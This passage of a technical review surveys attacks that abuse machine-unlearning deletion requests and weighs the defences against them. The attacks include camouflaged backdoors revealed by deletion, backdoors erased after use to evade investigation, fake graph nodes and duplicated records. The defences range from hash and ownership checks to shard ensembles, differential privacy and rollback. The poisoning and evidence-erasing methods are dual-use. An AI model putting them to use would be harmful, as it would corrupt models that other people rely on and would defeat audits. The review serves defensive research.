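The new attack is the best hidden before the deletion. After the deletion, *UBA-Inf* works as well as the new attack against SISA but much worse against first-order unlearning. First-order unlearning lowers the model's accuracy by about ten points, which an operator should notice, while SISA barely lowers it.

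The SISA result is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Deleting 250 of the 1,500 camouflage images leaves 2.5 camouflage images per poisoned image. When the researchers varied this ratio, the success rate before unlearning was 21.84% with two camouflage images per poisoned image and 12.67% with three. Retraining after the deletion should therefore produce a rate between these two, but the paper reports 89.01%. Even a model trained without any camouflage reached only 60.72%.

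Those comparison figures come from a single network, while the SISA test used two shards, and a trigger tuned to SISA could behave differently. These differences may explain part of the gap. Still, the ReVeil experiments are better evidence that the attack survives retraining, since the success rate returned to its earlier level after all the camouflage was deleted.

The first-order result raises a similar question, and here the paper's control experiments help to answer it. Each row of the next table describes the model's training data and the 250 images the provider then unlearned.

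| Training data | Images unlearned | Success before | Success after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | Random clean images | 3.93% | 7.29% | 86.29% |
| Clean images and poison | Random clean images | 60.72% | 83.64% | 85.65% |
| Clean images, poison and camouflage | Clean originals of the camouflage | 12.67% | 36.78% | 86.84% |
| Clean images, poison and camouflage | Camouflage | 12.67% | 87.87% | 83.24% |

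The clean model almost never responds to the trigger, so the trigger's effect depends on the poison. The clean model's accuracy also fell, from 93.68% to 86.29%, so most of the lost accuracy is a side effect of the unlearning method. In the model without camouflage, unlearning random clean images raised the success rate by 23 points, so the first-order update can evidently strengthen a backdoor by itself.

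In the full attack, unlearning the clean originals raised the success rate by 24 points and unlearning the camouflage raised it by 75, so about 51 points of the increase depend on removing the camouflage itself. The controls don't show how much of that increase would remain if the provider retrained without the same 250 images. The final rate of 87.87% is well above the 60.72% of a model that never had any camouflage, which suggests that the unlearning update overshoots.

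### Fake accounts in a network

Records in a graph are connected, like accounts in a social network or customers in a payment system. A graph neural network classifies each node, such as an account, using that node's features and those of linked nodes. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Attack by Unlearning* that a deletion request on a graph has to name an existing node or link. A person can close their own account but can't submit an invented one for deletion, so forged requests have no obvious equivalent for graphs.

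The attacker instead creates fake accounts, links them to real ones and later closes them. To plan this, the attacker needs a copy of the graph but no access to the provider's model. A substitute model supplies guesses for the labels the attacker doesn't know, and a single step approximates the provider's unlearning:

$$\theta_u \approx \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \Big( \sum_{v \in \text{retained}} \ell_v - \gamma \sum_{v \in \text{fake}} \ell_v \Big).$$

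Here η is the step size and γ sets how strongly the method forgets the fake accounts. The attacker adjusts these accounts' features and links to make the resulting model as inaccurate as possible. A second term in the attacker's objective keeps the model accurate when other people delete their accounts, so the damage doesn't appear too early.

In the main tests, the number of fake nodes was 5% of the number of original nodes, and each fake node had at most five links. The table shows accuracy when the provider unlearned the fake nodes with GIF, an influence-function method for graphs. The first three datasets are networks of scientific papers linked by citations.

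| Dataset | Before deletion | After deleting the crafted nodes | After deleting randomly generated nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6% | 61.0% | 84.4% |
| Citeseer | 73.8% | 20.7% | 73.6% |
| Pubmed | 83.5% | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Flickr | 43.2% | 28.6% | 43.5% |

The results on Pubmed varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 14 percentage points. With other unlearning methods, careful design of the contributed nodes mattered less, and deleting even random nodes could lower accuracy sharply. Under CEU, another influence-based method, deleting randomly generated nodes on Pubmed lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 38.5%. Under gradient ascent on Cora, deleting random nodes lowered it from 83.0% to 51.7%, and deleting crafted nodes lowered it from 82.6% to 47.9%.

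Zhang and colleagues tested only approximate unlearning. Full retraining should defeat the attack, because deleting every fake node restores the original graph. A model trained on the original Pubmed graph was 83.1% accurate. Retraining doesn't remove the poison in a poison-and-camouflage attack, because the attacker leaves it in the training data. The graph attack reduces overall accuracy, and the experiments don't show whether it could change the classification of one chosen account.

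### Useful records and duplicates

The planted records don't have to contain anything false. The condensed records in Ma and colleagues' attack improve the model until the attacker withdraws them. Approximate unlearning is especially risky here because each condensed record contains information that the model also learned from many other people's data, so removing the record can damage what the model learned from that other data.

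Ye and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who adds copies of some training data to the training set and later asks the provider to unlearn them. They find that unlearning the copies can seriously degrade the model in some settings. One reason is that, in gradient ascent, a step that raises the loss on a copy also raises it on the identical original, which the provider meant to keep.

Ye and colleagues also find that retraining can fail to remove the influence of duplicated data. Suppose an attacker has added a second copy of (10, 5) to the five records, and the owner of the original asks for its deletion. The provider removes the original and retrains, but the copy remains. The new line is the same as the line fitted to the original five records, and it predicts 4.6 at x = 8. A line fitted without either copy would predict 8.0. The provider has carried out the request as submitted, yet the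 owner's data still affect the predicted price. Removing exact duplicates before training would prevent this, but Ye and colleagues made near-duplicates that escaped deduplication.

### Deleting the evidence

An attacker can also use deletion to switch a backdoor off. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that works from the start and that the attacker removes after use, so that a later investigation finds a normal model. The attacker uses a substitute model to design a trigger that is meant to work after training but stop working once the provider has unlearned a small part of the poisoned data. These two goals conflict, so the method adjusts the optimisation steps to reduce the interference between them.

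On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked on 98.36% of images. After the provider unlearned 250 poisoned images, the trigger worked on 25.12% with a first-order method and 4.42% with unrolling SGD. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.34% to 90.05% with the first-order method and 82.93% with unrolling SGD, so the clean-up could attract attention. The same kind of unlearning also weakened ordinary backdoors. The success rate of COMBAT, an earlier attack, fell from 98.53% to 45.97% with the first-order method.

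Evidence of the backdoor may remain in the provider's data after the deletion. Five per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is about 2,500 images, so about 2,250 poisoned images are still there. In the paper's tests, the backdoor succeeded 89.93% of the time in models trained with 3% poison and 98.36% of the time in those trained with 5%. If the provider later retrains on the remaining data, which contain about 4.5% poison, the backdoor will probably return at nearly full strength. To prevent that, the attacker would have to request the deletion of most or all of the poisoned images, which would be much more conspicuous. An operator who suspects that someone has removed a backdoor this way should therefore keep the earlier model for comparison and examine the stored training data as well as the current parameters.

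## Screening deletion requests

Before deleting anything, an operator can check who is asking and whether the request matches a training record. These checks take little work and mostly give a yes-or-no answer, so they should come first. A hostile request can still pass them, and the operator then has to judge it by how the deletion would change the model.

### Identity, record numbers and hashes

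The safest request form accepts no data. The requester proves who they are, the provider looks up their records, and the requester selects the ones to delete. An attacker can't use this form to request the deletion of an invented record like (8, −5.4), which raised the prediction at x = 8 from 4.6 to 9.8.

A provider that doesn't hold the training data can compare hashes instead. In the service that Ma and colleagues describe, an outside developer trains the model and prepares a table with the hash of every training record. When a user uploads a record to be deleted, the provider rejects the request if the record's hash isn't in the table. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so this check stops altered photographs and optimised forget sets. It also blocks an honest request if the user's phone has compressed the photograph since they submitted it for training.

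A matching hash doesn't show that the record belongs to the requester, since anyone who downloads a public photograph can compute its hash. *From Anchors to Supervision* warns that attackers may upload other users' data to have it forgotten without permission. Proof of ownership is therefore a separate check, and it matters most when an attacker could otherwise choose records from the whole training set, as in Zhao and colleagues' 2023 deletion attack. In the five-point regression, this check means that only the owner of (10, 5) can raise the price at x = 8 by more than 0.02 with a deletion. It doesn't stop attackers from deleting records they planted themselves.

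*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* argues that no defence can fully prevent an attack whose deletion requests contain only clean data. A hash check might still stop the attack in that paper, because the requests are for trigger-free versions of the planted images. If the provider trained only on the triggered versions, the clean ones have no match in the table. But the paper's training formula adds the triggered images to a clean dataset, and if that dataset includes the originals, the requests pass the check.

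Corrections are harder to check, because they always introduce data that the provider hasn't stored. Proof of ownership stops strangers from editing someone's record, but attackers can still edit their own. The provider can ask for evidence that the old version was wrong. It can also correct the record in its files but only remove the old version from the model, without adding the new one. For the edit that moves (3, 3) to (8, 3), the prediction at x = 8 would then fall by 0.06 instead of 0.60. However, the model wouldn't learn from honest corrections either.

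### Accepting uploads that are close enough

A provider can avoid rejecting compressed photographs by accepting any upload within a set distance of a stored record. Huang and colleagues tested six ways to measure this distance. Four compare hashes designed to change only slightly when the image does. The fifth, LPIPS, compares features that a neural network extracts from the images, and the sixth compares the pixels directly. Only the pixel comparison requires the provider to keep the images themselves.

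The test used 100 CIFAR-10 images. Honest users submitted copies saved as JPEG files at various quality settings, and attackers submitted images optimised to damage the model. The researchers scored each distance measure by its AUROC, the probability that a random attacker's image lies farther from the stored data than a random honest user's. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

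Most scores were above 0.7 when the attacker could change the images without limit. Keeping the changes small made the attack slightly less effective, but many scores fell well below 0.5. The hostile images were then closer to the originals than the honest JPEG copies were, and LPIPS went from one of the best measures to the worst. A provider couldn't fix this by rejecting the uploads closest to the originals, because an honest user's unaltered original would be the closest of all.

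The distance between an uploaded record and the original is a poor guide to the request's effect, because a small change to a record can have a large effect on the update. Suppose the owner of (10, 5) uploads (10, 4.5) instead, and the provider applies the second-order update with the full-data Hessian. The residual changes from −0.4 to −0.9, so the prediction at x = 8 rises by 0.61 instead of 0.27.

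### Using the stored record instead of the upload

Huang and colleagues propose that the provider use an upload only to find the closest stored record, then unlearn that record. The altered data never reach the unlearning algorithm. In the example above, the provider would unlearn (10, 5), and the extra half unit would have no effect.

This protocol also needs an ownership check. Otherwise, a stranger could delete the most influential record in the data, (10, 5), by uploading (9, 5), whose closest match is that record. The protocol must also limit the distance between an upload and its match, because every upload has a closest match, however different the two are. Without a limit, uploading the invented record (8, −5.4) would delete its closest match, (1, 1), even though the owner of (1, 1) never requested deletion.

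Even with both safeguards, the protocol can't stop an attacker who chooses genuine records well, as Huang and colleagues' harmful ten-image selections show.

### Letting the provider write the forget set

A language model may have learned about a person from thousands of documents, so there may be no single record to look up. With MAGE, the method in *From Anchors to Supervision* (April 2026), the requester provides only a name or short description, called an anchor. The provider then queries its own model to find out what to remove.

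MAGE queries the model about the subject ten times and extracts names from the answers. In the tests on famous people, it kept names that appeared in at least two answers. It then queries the model about the subject in connection with each name to build a network of associations. It generates questions from linked pairs in this network, with the subject as the answer, and these form the forget set. It also generates questions about neighbouring subjects, which the provider can use to protect the model's knowledge of them.

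The requester never supplies any training text, so they can't hide a trigger or an optimised string in it. The drawback is less control over what the model loses. The next table gives results for Llama 2, averaged over eight famous people. The unlearning method is NPO (negative preference optimisation), which is related to gradient ascent. ELUDe is a forget set written from Wikipedia pages with the help of another model. Higher scores mean the model has more knowledge.

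| Forget set | Knowledge of the subject | Knowledge of neighbouring subjects | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| ELUDe | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| MAGE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

MAGE removed slightly more information about the subject than ELUDe did, but both cut the model's trivia score by more than half. This result doesn't fit the abstract's claim that MAGE preserves overall utility. Plain gradient ascent did less collateral damage but left the subject's score at 0.54.

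Most people who ask for erasure are not famous. A second test came closer to their situation by using invented authors whom a model had learned about only through extra training. Before unlearning, the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 0.95. After NPO, the overlap was 0.25 with MAGE's forget set and 0.03 with the benchmark's own. A provider that relies on anchors may therefore erase information about private individuals less thoroughly than information about celebrities.

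The main experiments don't include hostile requests. An anchor would probably not stop the attack that removes one subject through legitimate requests about others, because the attacker only has to name subjects.

### Searching for edited records with unusual gradients

Once a request has passed these checks, the provider can look for signs of an attack in the data or the model. Qian and colleagues propose this kind of defence against their own image-editing attack. The gradients of the edited images must together approximate the gradient of the mislabelled target, so they should differ from those of other images in their class.

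The provider first carries out the requests and calculates a gradient g for every training record under the new parameters. Within each class, it then looks for a set Q of m representative records, called medoids, that minimises

$$\sum_j \min_{i \in Q} \lVert g_j - g_i \rVert.$$

The method tries to minimize the total distance from each record to its closest medoid. An exact search would take too long, so it adds medoids one at a time, then swaps them with other records as long as the total falls. To save more time, it estimates each candidate's benefit from a random sample of records.

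Medoids are usually typical records, but when the search can use many of them, a record with an unusual gradient becomes a medoid with few or no other records near it. To remove possible attackers' records, the provider unlearns these isolated medoids. Qian and colleagues don't define exactly how isolated a medoid has to be.

The table shows the results. The SISA rows are for CIFAR-10, with the defence applied to the three attacked shards. The other rows are for a small network on the dog and fish images.

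| Unlearning method | Images edited | Success, undefended | Success, defended | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 4% | 52.5% | 0% | 62.9% | 74.2% |
| SISA | 6% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| SISA | 8% | 87.5% | 5.0% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| SISA | 10% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 61.2% | 71.1% |
| First-order | 4% | 65.0% | 0% | 88.6% | 82.7% |
| First-order | 6% | 77.5% | 0% | 88.3% | 82.4% |
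| First-order | 8% | 97.5% | 0% | 77.2% | 81.5% |
| First-order | 10% | 100% | 0% | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Unrolling SGD | 4% | 62.5% | 0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Unrolling SGD | 6% | 85.0% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 82.7% |
| Unrolling SGD | 8% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 76.9% | 82.7% |
| Unrolling SGD | 10% | 100% | 0% | 74.9% | 82.6% |

The defence nearly eliminates the attack in every row of the table. Qian and colleagues also say that it preserves accuracy or slightly improves it, but this is true of only some rows. With the first-order method and 4% of images edited, the defence lowers accuracy from 88.6% to 82.7%. The defended accuracy on this dataset is always between 80% and 84%, so the defence appears to improve accuracy only where the attack had already pushed it below that range. Under SISA, accuracy rises by a surprisingly large 10 to 11 points. The table doesn't give the models' accuracy before the attack,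 so it isn't clear how much of this rise is a recovery.

These experiments cover only attacked models, so they don't show what the defence does when every request is honest. The five-point regression suggests that it could do harm even then. If the search treats the five records as one class and uses three medoids, it chooses (2, 2), (4, 4) and (10, 5). The last two have no other records assigned to them, so the provider would unlearn both. The remaining three records lie on y = x, so the prediction at x = 8 would rise from 4.6 to 8.0, which is as much damage as the worst deletion does.

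The experiments also don't include an attacker who plans for the defence. Only the average gradient of the edited images has to resemble the target's, so an attacker with more images might be able to make each one less unusual. The search examines only records that are still in the training set, so it can't find anything wrong with a record removed by a plain deletion.

### Shrinking unusually large updates

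In federated learning, the server can check only the clients' updates. In tests on handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues found that malicious clients sent larger updates than honest clients in the early rounds. Their defence uses the interquartile range, which is the width of the range covered by the middle half of the values. The server flags updates that are unusually large by this measure and shrinks them by multiplying them by a fixed number, such as 0.1.

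Chen and colleagues' description leaves the exact threshold unclear. They write that updates above the upper quartile count as malicious, but the common rule flags only values that exceed the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. Taken literally, their rule would flag about five of 20 clients in every round, even if all were honest.

Cutting flagged updates to a tenth lowered the FedMUA attack's average success rate from 91% to 35% on the Purchase data, from 84% to 15% on MNIST and from 93% to 58% on CIFAR-10. The defence still failed on more than half of the CIFAR-10 targets, so it can't be the only one. Two existing methods did worse. Adversarial training left an average success rate of 65% even when 90% of the samples were adversarial, and an anomaly detector lowered the rate by only 20% on average.

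An attacker who knows the rule can try to keep its update below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and the server cuts an update of size 4 to 0.4. If the attacker shrinks the update to 1.4 before sending it, the server accepts it in full, and it has 3.5 times as much effect. The attacker can estimate a safe size from its own ordinary updates. It can also make smaller edits. With edits limited to 60% of the full distance to the target, and no defence in place, FedMUA still succeeded on 65% to 90% of the Purchase targets and 75% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 targets. Chen and colleagues don't report how large those updates were or test them against the rule, so it is unknown how many would escape it.

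The rule could also interfere with honest deletions. A bank may send large updates simply because its customers differ from everyone else's. If the server cuts the bank's unlearning update to a tenth, much of the data that those customers wanted removed could still affect the shared model. Chen and colleagues give no false-alarm rate.

### Data that look harmless until someone withdraws them

Poison detectors examine the training data before anyone asks for a deletion. Many look for records whose internal features in the network are unusual. Ma and colleagues tested five detectors on CIFAR-10, using three ordinary backdoor attacks and their own helpful condensed records. The detectors caught between 57.5% and 100% of the ordinary backdoor samples and none of the condensed records.

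The detectors look for data that harm training, and the condensed records don't, so this result doesn't mean that the detectors malfunctioned. Ma and colleagues suggest checking how much the model must change to forget a record, because their condensed records required larger changes than normal ones. They also suggest testing the model on a separate validation set after each deletion, but they tested neither idea as a defence. A validation set would reveal the 20-point accuracy losses their attack causes, but it would probably miss a change to one customer's price.

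For a least-squares model, the operator can look for such changes directly by using the deletion formula to calculate how a request would move each customer's prediction. The operator should compare the new predictions with those of the model at the last audit, not the model just before the request. Otherwise, an attacker can divide the damage among many requests, as with the nine camouflage records at (8, 5). The operator can't tell from the formula whether the requester intended the damage.

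### Why most alarms are false

Hostile requests are probably rare, and this makes even a good detector hard to use. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It therefore flags 9 hostile requests and about 500 honest ones, and the share of flagged requests that are hostile is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 9{,}990} = \frac{9}{508.5} \approx 1.8\%.$$

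If the provider refused every flagged request, it would refuse about 55 honest people for each attacker. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for even half of the flagged requests to be hostile. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever honest requests greatly outnumber hostile ones.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the hostile share to about 24% if the two made their mistakes independently, but they probably wouldn't. People who differ from most others in the data have influential records for innocent reasons, and those records also tend to have unusual gradients and take more computation to unlearn. Such a person may be the only customer with a large house, or one of very few from a particular postcode. The detectors would therefore repeatedly flag the same innocent people, some of whom would belong to minorities.

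A flag is more useful as a reason to look for other evidence. For example, staff could check whether several flagged requests come from linked accounts, or whether the requester contributed the records shortly before asking to have them deleted.

### When the GDPR permits refusal or delay

The GDPR also limits what a provider can do with a suspicious request. Under Article 12, the provider has one month to tell the person what action it has taken. It can extend this by two more months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, but it has to explain the delay within the first month. This leaves some time for a manual review. The provider can also ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the person's identity.

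Article 12 lets a provider refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, when the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and gives repeated requests as an example. The provider has to demonstrate that the request meets this standard, and a flag that is wrong 98% of the time would hardly be enough evidence. A provider that refuses must give its reasons within a month and tell the person that they can complain to the regulator or go to court.

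Article 17 grants erasure only on certain grounds, so a provider can refuse a request if none of them applies. One ground is a person's objection to processing based on the provider's legitimate interests, but the provider can keep the data if it has overriding legitimate grounds. It cannot use such grounds to keep the data when processing is based on consent alone and the person withdraws that consent.

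The article also lists exceptions for freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public-interest tasks, public health, certain archiving, research and statistical purposes, and legal claims. The list does not include harm to a model or to another customer's price. The statistical exception does not cover setting personal prices, because Recital 162 of the regulation excludes decisions about particular people from statistical purposes. The exception for legal claims may let a provider keep records it needs as evidence against a suspected attacker.

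These rules protect only personal data, so they don't cover an invented record that describes nobody. A provider that can show a planted record is invented therefore has more freedom in handling it. The two articles also don't say how soon a provider must change a trained model after erasing a record from its database. How long it can wait depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data.

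### Checks and the attacks they stop

| Check | Forged request | Edited records | Well-chosen genuine deletions | Planted data, later deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of ownership | Not if the form accepts uploads | Stops edits to other people's records | Stops deletion of other people's records | No |
| Record number or exact hash | Yes | Confirms only the old version | No | No, if the attacker requests the planted records themselves |
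| Distance to stored records | Only crude forgeries | No | No | No |
| Closest stored record | Yes, with ownership and distance checks | Turns the edit into a deletion | No | No |
| Anchor (language models) | Stops uploaded text | Not applicable | Probably not | Not tested |
| Gradient medoids | Not tested | Success at most 5% in tests | No | Not tested |
| Shrinking large updates (federated) | Not tested | Success still 15% to 58% | Not tested | Not tested |
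| Poison detectors | No | Not tested | No | Catch many ordinary backdoors, miss helpful records |
| Deletion formula (least squares) | Not applicable | Not without changes | Shows the damage, not the motive | Shows the damage, not the motive |
| Accuracy test after unlearning | Shows broad damage | Can miss targeted errors | Can miss targeted errors | Shows broad damage |

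## Limiting what any deletion can do

Even if a provider can't tell hostile deletion requests from honest ones, it can build a model that changes little after a small number of deletions. Some of the methods below provably limit this change, no matter who sends the requests. Others only reduce the damage or make it easier to notice.

### Many models and a median

If each model trains on its own shard of the data, deleting a record changes only one model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this to prove limits on how much deletions can change a vote among classifiers. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) extends the idea to regression by taking the median of the models' predictions.

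Suppose eleven shard models predict 4.1, 4.2 and so on up to 5.1 for one customer. The median is the sixth value, 4.6. Two deletions change at most two models. To raise the price as much as possible, an attacker would push the two lowest predictions above all the others, which makes the sixth value 4.8. Pushing the two highest below all the others makes it 4.4. The price therefore stays between 4.4 and 4.8 whichever two records the attacker deletes, including records planted earlier. An average has no such limit, since a single prediction of a million would raise it to over 90,000.

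Hammoudeh and Lowd turn this reasoning into a formula. If T is the number of models (an odd number) and m of them predict no more than the highest acceptable price, the median stays acceptable after any

$$R = m - \lceil T/2 \rceil$$

deletions. With a highest acceptable price of 4.85, m is 8 and R is 8 − 6 = 2. In a vote, each deletion can take one vote from the winning label and give it to the runner-up, so the result survives a number of deletions equal to about half the winner's lead. Either way, the provider needs at least twice as many shards as the deletions it wants to withstand.

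This guarantee is consistent with Qian and colleagues' successful attack on SISA, which edited images in at least three of five shards, because it never covers changes to a majority of the models. Protection depends on how many shards contain the attacker's records, not on how many records are deleted. Five hundred deletions in one shard change only one vote, so an attacker could have more effect by deleting one record from each of three shards, which could decide the outcome.

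An edit counts as two changes, because it removes one record and adds another that may belong to a different shard. Levine and Feizi choose a record's shard by a hash of the record itself, so changes to other records never move it to a different shard. They also fix the random seeds used in training.

The shards must not share any calculation based on user data. If a provider scales inputs or selects features using all its records, one deletion can affect every model. Levine and Feizi corrected an existing network implementation that scaled its inputs using the whole training set even when it trained on a small part. Hammoudeh and Lowd left their features unstandardised to avoid the same problem.

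### What the shards cost in accuracy

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so its predictions get worse as the number of shards grows. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of deletions or insertions after which the ensemble still provably classifies half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Shards | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
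|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |

On CIFAR-10, nine changes amount to about 0.02% of the training set, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that most of the image attacks use. Adding shards can weaken the guarantee. On GTSRB, doubling the number of shards made the models so inaccurate that they predicted the same label less often, and the winning label's lead shrank.

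Levine and Feizi kept about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a variant whose models share features learned from all the training images but not their labels. The variant protects only against changed labels, because deleting an image could alter the shared features and therefore every model. Features learned from public data that nobody can ask to delete would avoid this problem.

For regression, Hammoudeh and Lowd tested five datasets, including one of about 2,600 house sales in Ames. For Ames, they guaranteed that half of the test predictions would stay within 15% of the true price even if an attacker changed up to 1% of the records. In the Ames ensembles that split the data most finely, each model trained on only about ten homes. Across all five datasets, the finest splits reduced the share of predictions within the tolerance by up to 28%, even without an attack.

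The formula for R is often too pessimistic because it assumes that one deletion can move a shard's prediction anywhere. Suppose each of the eight models at or below 4.85 needs at least two deletions to rise above that value. The attacker must move three models, which takes at least six deletions, so any five deletions are safe instead of any two. Hammoudeh and Lowd check whether one deletion is enough to move a model by retraining each shard's model without each record in turn. For linear shard models, the deletion formula gives the same answer without retraining. Certificates for a fixed regression, such as ACRE's, could show that a model needs more than two deletions.

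They also tested a single model that predicts the median value of a customer's nearest neighbours. When it used about half the training set as neighbours, it guaranteed 30% of the Ames predictions against changes to 4% of the records, but the shard ensembles guaranteed more predictions when the attacker could change only a few records.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy drawback of publishing the exact median of people's values. The median reveals one person's value, and a deletion can make it reveal another's. For example, the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3. If the person whose value is 5 has it deleted and the provider reports the lower of the two middle values, the published median becomes 2, which belongs to someone who never asked for a deletion.

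### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The provider adds random noise during training, so the same data can produce different models. In the definition used in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(X) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(X') \in O] + \delta$$

for every set of outcomes O and every two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record. An outcome could be a price above 6 for a particular customer.

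If δ is zero, applying the inequality once for each deletion shows that k deletions change the probability by a factor of at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, ten deletions give a factor of 2.7, so a 1% chance of a harmful price can rise to at most 2.7%. Fifty deletions, 0.5% of a dataset of 10,000, give a factor of 148, so the bound on the same 1% chance is above 100% and rules nothing out. The bound is still useful only for very rare outcomes. For example, a one-in-a-million chance could rise to at most 148 in a million. If δ isn't zero, it also grows with the number of deletions. Fifty deletions multiply it by about 1,400, so a δ of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1.4%.

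When prices can't be negative and δ is zero, the same factor limits the price averaged over the random noise. An average of 4.6 could rise to at most 5.08 after one deletion and 12.5 after ten. The limit for ten deletions is higher than the 8.0 that the worst deletion produces in the unprotected five-point regression.

A smaller ε strengthens the guarantee but requires more noise. One standard method adds noise whose typical size is the largest effect any record could have, divided by ε. In the five-point regression, that effect is at least 3.4, so with ε = 0.1 the typical noise would be at least 34 on a price of 4.6. Differential privacy is practical only when each record's influence is already small, as it is for an average over a large dataset.

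Cohen and colleagues mention an extreme version in which the provider makes ε small enough to cover everyone who might ask for deletion, publishes one model and ignores all later requests, so no request can change a prediction. But they consider definitions like this too restrictive, because even publishing an exact sum would violate them.

### Robust regression and limits on leverage

Robust regression reduces the influence of unusual records. Huber's loss, for example, stops a record's influence from growing once its residual passes a set size, while RANSAC is designed to find and remove outliers. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that these methods are mainly meant for random errors, and that an attacker can craft records that don't look influential. They add that the guarantee for TRIM, Jagielski and colleagues' defence, covers the model's average error, not individual predictions.

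Limiting residuals does not reduce the effect of deleting (10, 5) from the five-point regression. Huber's loss with a threshold of 1 fits the same line as least squares, because no residual exceeds 1. The provider has to limit the record's leverage instead.

A penalty on large coefficients limits how much any single deletion can change a prediction. If the provider minimises the sum of squared residuals plus 50 times the squared slope, the line becomes y = 2.2 + 0.2x, and the leverage of (10, 5) falls from 0.92 to 0.56. The prediction at x = 8 becomes 3.8. Deleting (10, 5) lowers it to 3.0, and no other single deletion changes it by more. The penalty cuts the largest change from a single deletion from 3.4 to 0.8, but it also doubles the sum of squared residuals from 2 to 4 and lowers this customer's price by 0.8 before anyone attacks.

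The provider could instead treat every input above 5 as 5. The record (10, 5) becomes (5, 5), so all five records lie on y = x and no single deletion changes any prediction. The protection is complete only because the altered records happen to form a straight line. However, every customer with an input above 5 now gets the same price, although those may be the customers for whom the differences matter most.

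Some unlearning algorithms use a similar penalty only in the update. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (Thakur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds a damping term to the Hessian, which stabilizes the calculation by keeping a denominator much like 1 − h_i away from zero. Damping only the update doesn't limit how much full retraining would change the model, and strong damping can leave part of the deleted record's influence in place.

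### Watching predictions and rolling back

A provider can also compare the model's predictions on a fixed set of test inputs before and after each batch of deletions. If a prediction changes by more than a set tolerance, the provider restores the previous model and investigates.

For a linear model, a short list can cover every customer if the inputs are well chosen. Two predictions determine a straight line, so watching x = 2 and x = 4 also fixes the change at x = 8:

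$$\Delta f(8) = 3\,\Delta f(4) - 2\,\Delta f(2).$$

With a tolerance of 0.1 for each watched input, the price at x = 8 could still move by 0.5 without triggering an alarm. Watching x = 2 and x = 10 instead limits the change at x = 8 to 0.1, because the customer's input lies between the watched ones. A regression with 20 parameters needs at least 20 watched inputs that vary in different ways.

No comparably short list covers a deep network, because its prediction can change for one input and stay nearly the same for others. An attacker who knows the list can look for deletions that don't affect anything on it. FedMUA is already designed to keep other predictions unchanged, and a backdoor affects only inputs that carry a trigger, which the provider's test inputs won't contain. The tolerance also has to exceed the normal variation between training runs, so attacks with small effects can go undetected.

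Rollback can only be temporary, because the previous model still reflects the records that people asked to delete. If the change remains after full retraining, the provider needs new data for that part of the input range, or a person to set the affected prices.

Staff can find the request responsible by splitting the batch in half and testing each half. This can fail when records have a large effect only together, like the nine camouflage records at (8, 5).

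### Replacing deleted records with similar ones

In their 2025 paper on adversarial unlearning, Jasiorski and colleagues propose a repair method called healing. The provider keeps some records out of training as spares. When someone asks for a deletion, the provider unlearns the record, finds the most similar spare, and briefly trains the model on that spare together with the remaining data. If no spare is similar enough, the provider does not replace the record.

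The experiments reserved about 30% of the training images and unlearned 25 images from one class. The table gives accuracy before and after healing, using the best result from the longer of two training periods. AFHQ is a collection of animal photographs.

| Dataset | Unlearning method | Retrained model | After unlearning | After healing | Best result used spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fisher | 98.87% | 84.36% | 98.98% | Yes |
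| MNIST | Influence | 98.87% | 90.16% | 99.03% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Fisher | 90.97% | 66.76% | 91.41% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence | 90.97% | 80.33% | 91.21% | No |
| AFHQ | Fisher | 99.40% | 96.87% | 99.67% | Yes |
| AFHQ | Influence | 99.40% | 91.67% | 99.73% | No |

Accuracy recovered fully in every row of the table, but probably mostly because of the extra training. In two rows, training on the remaining data without any spares worked best. The comparison also favours spares, because Jasiorski and colleagues tried several ways of choosing them and the table shows only the best.

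In the earlier test on the 25 handwritten digits with the worst output scores, influence unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy to 11.7%. Five passes of healing raised it to 87.73% with similar spares and 92.65% with random ones, so using similar spares didn't help. After Fisher unlearning, similar spares helped slightly, giving 98.90% accuracy compared with 98.49% for random ones.

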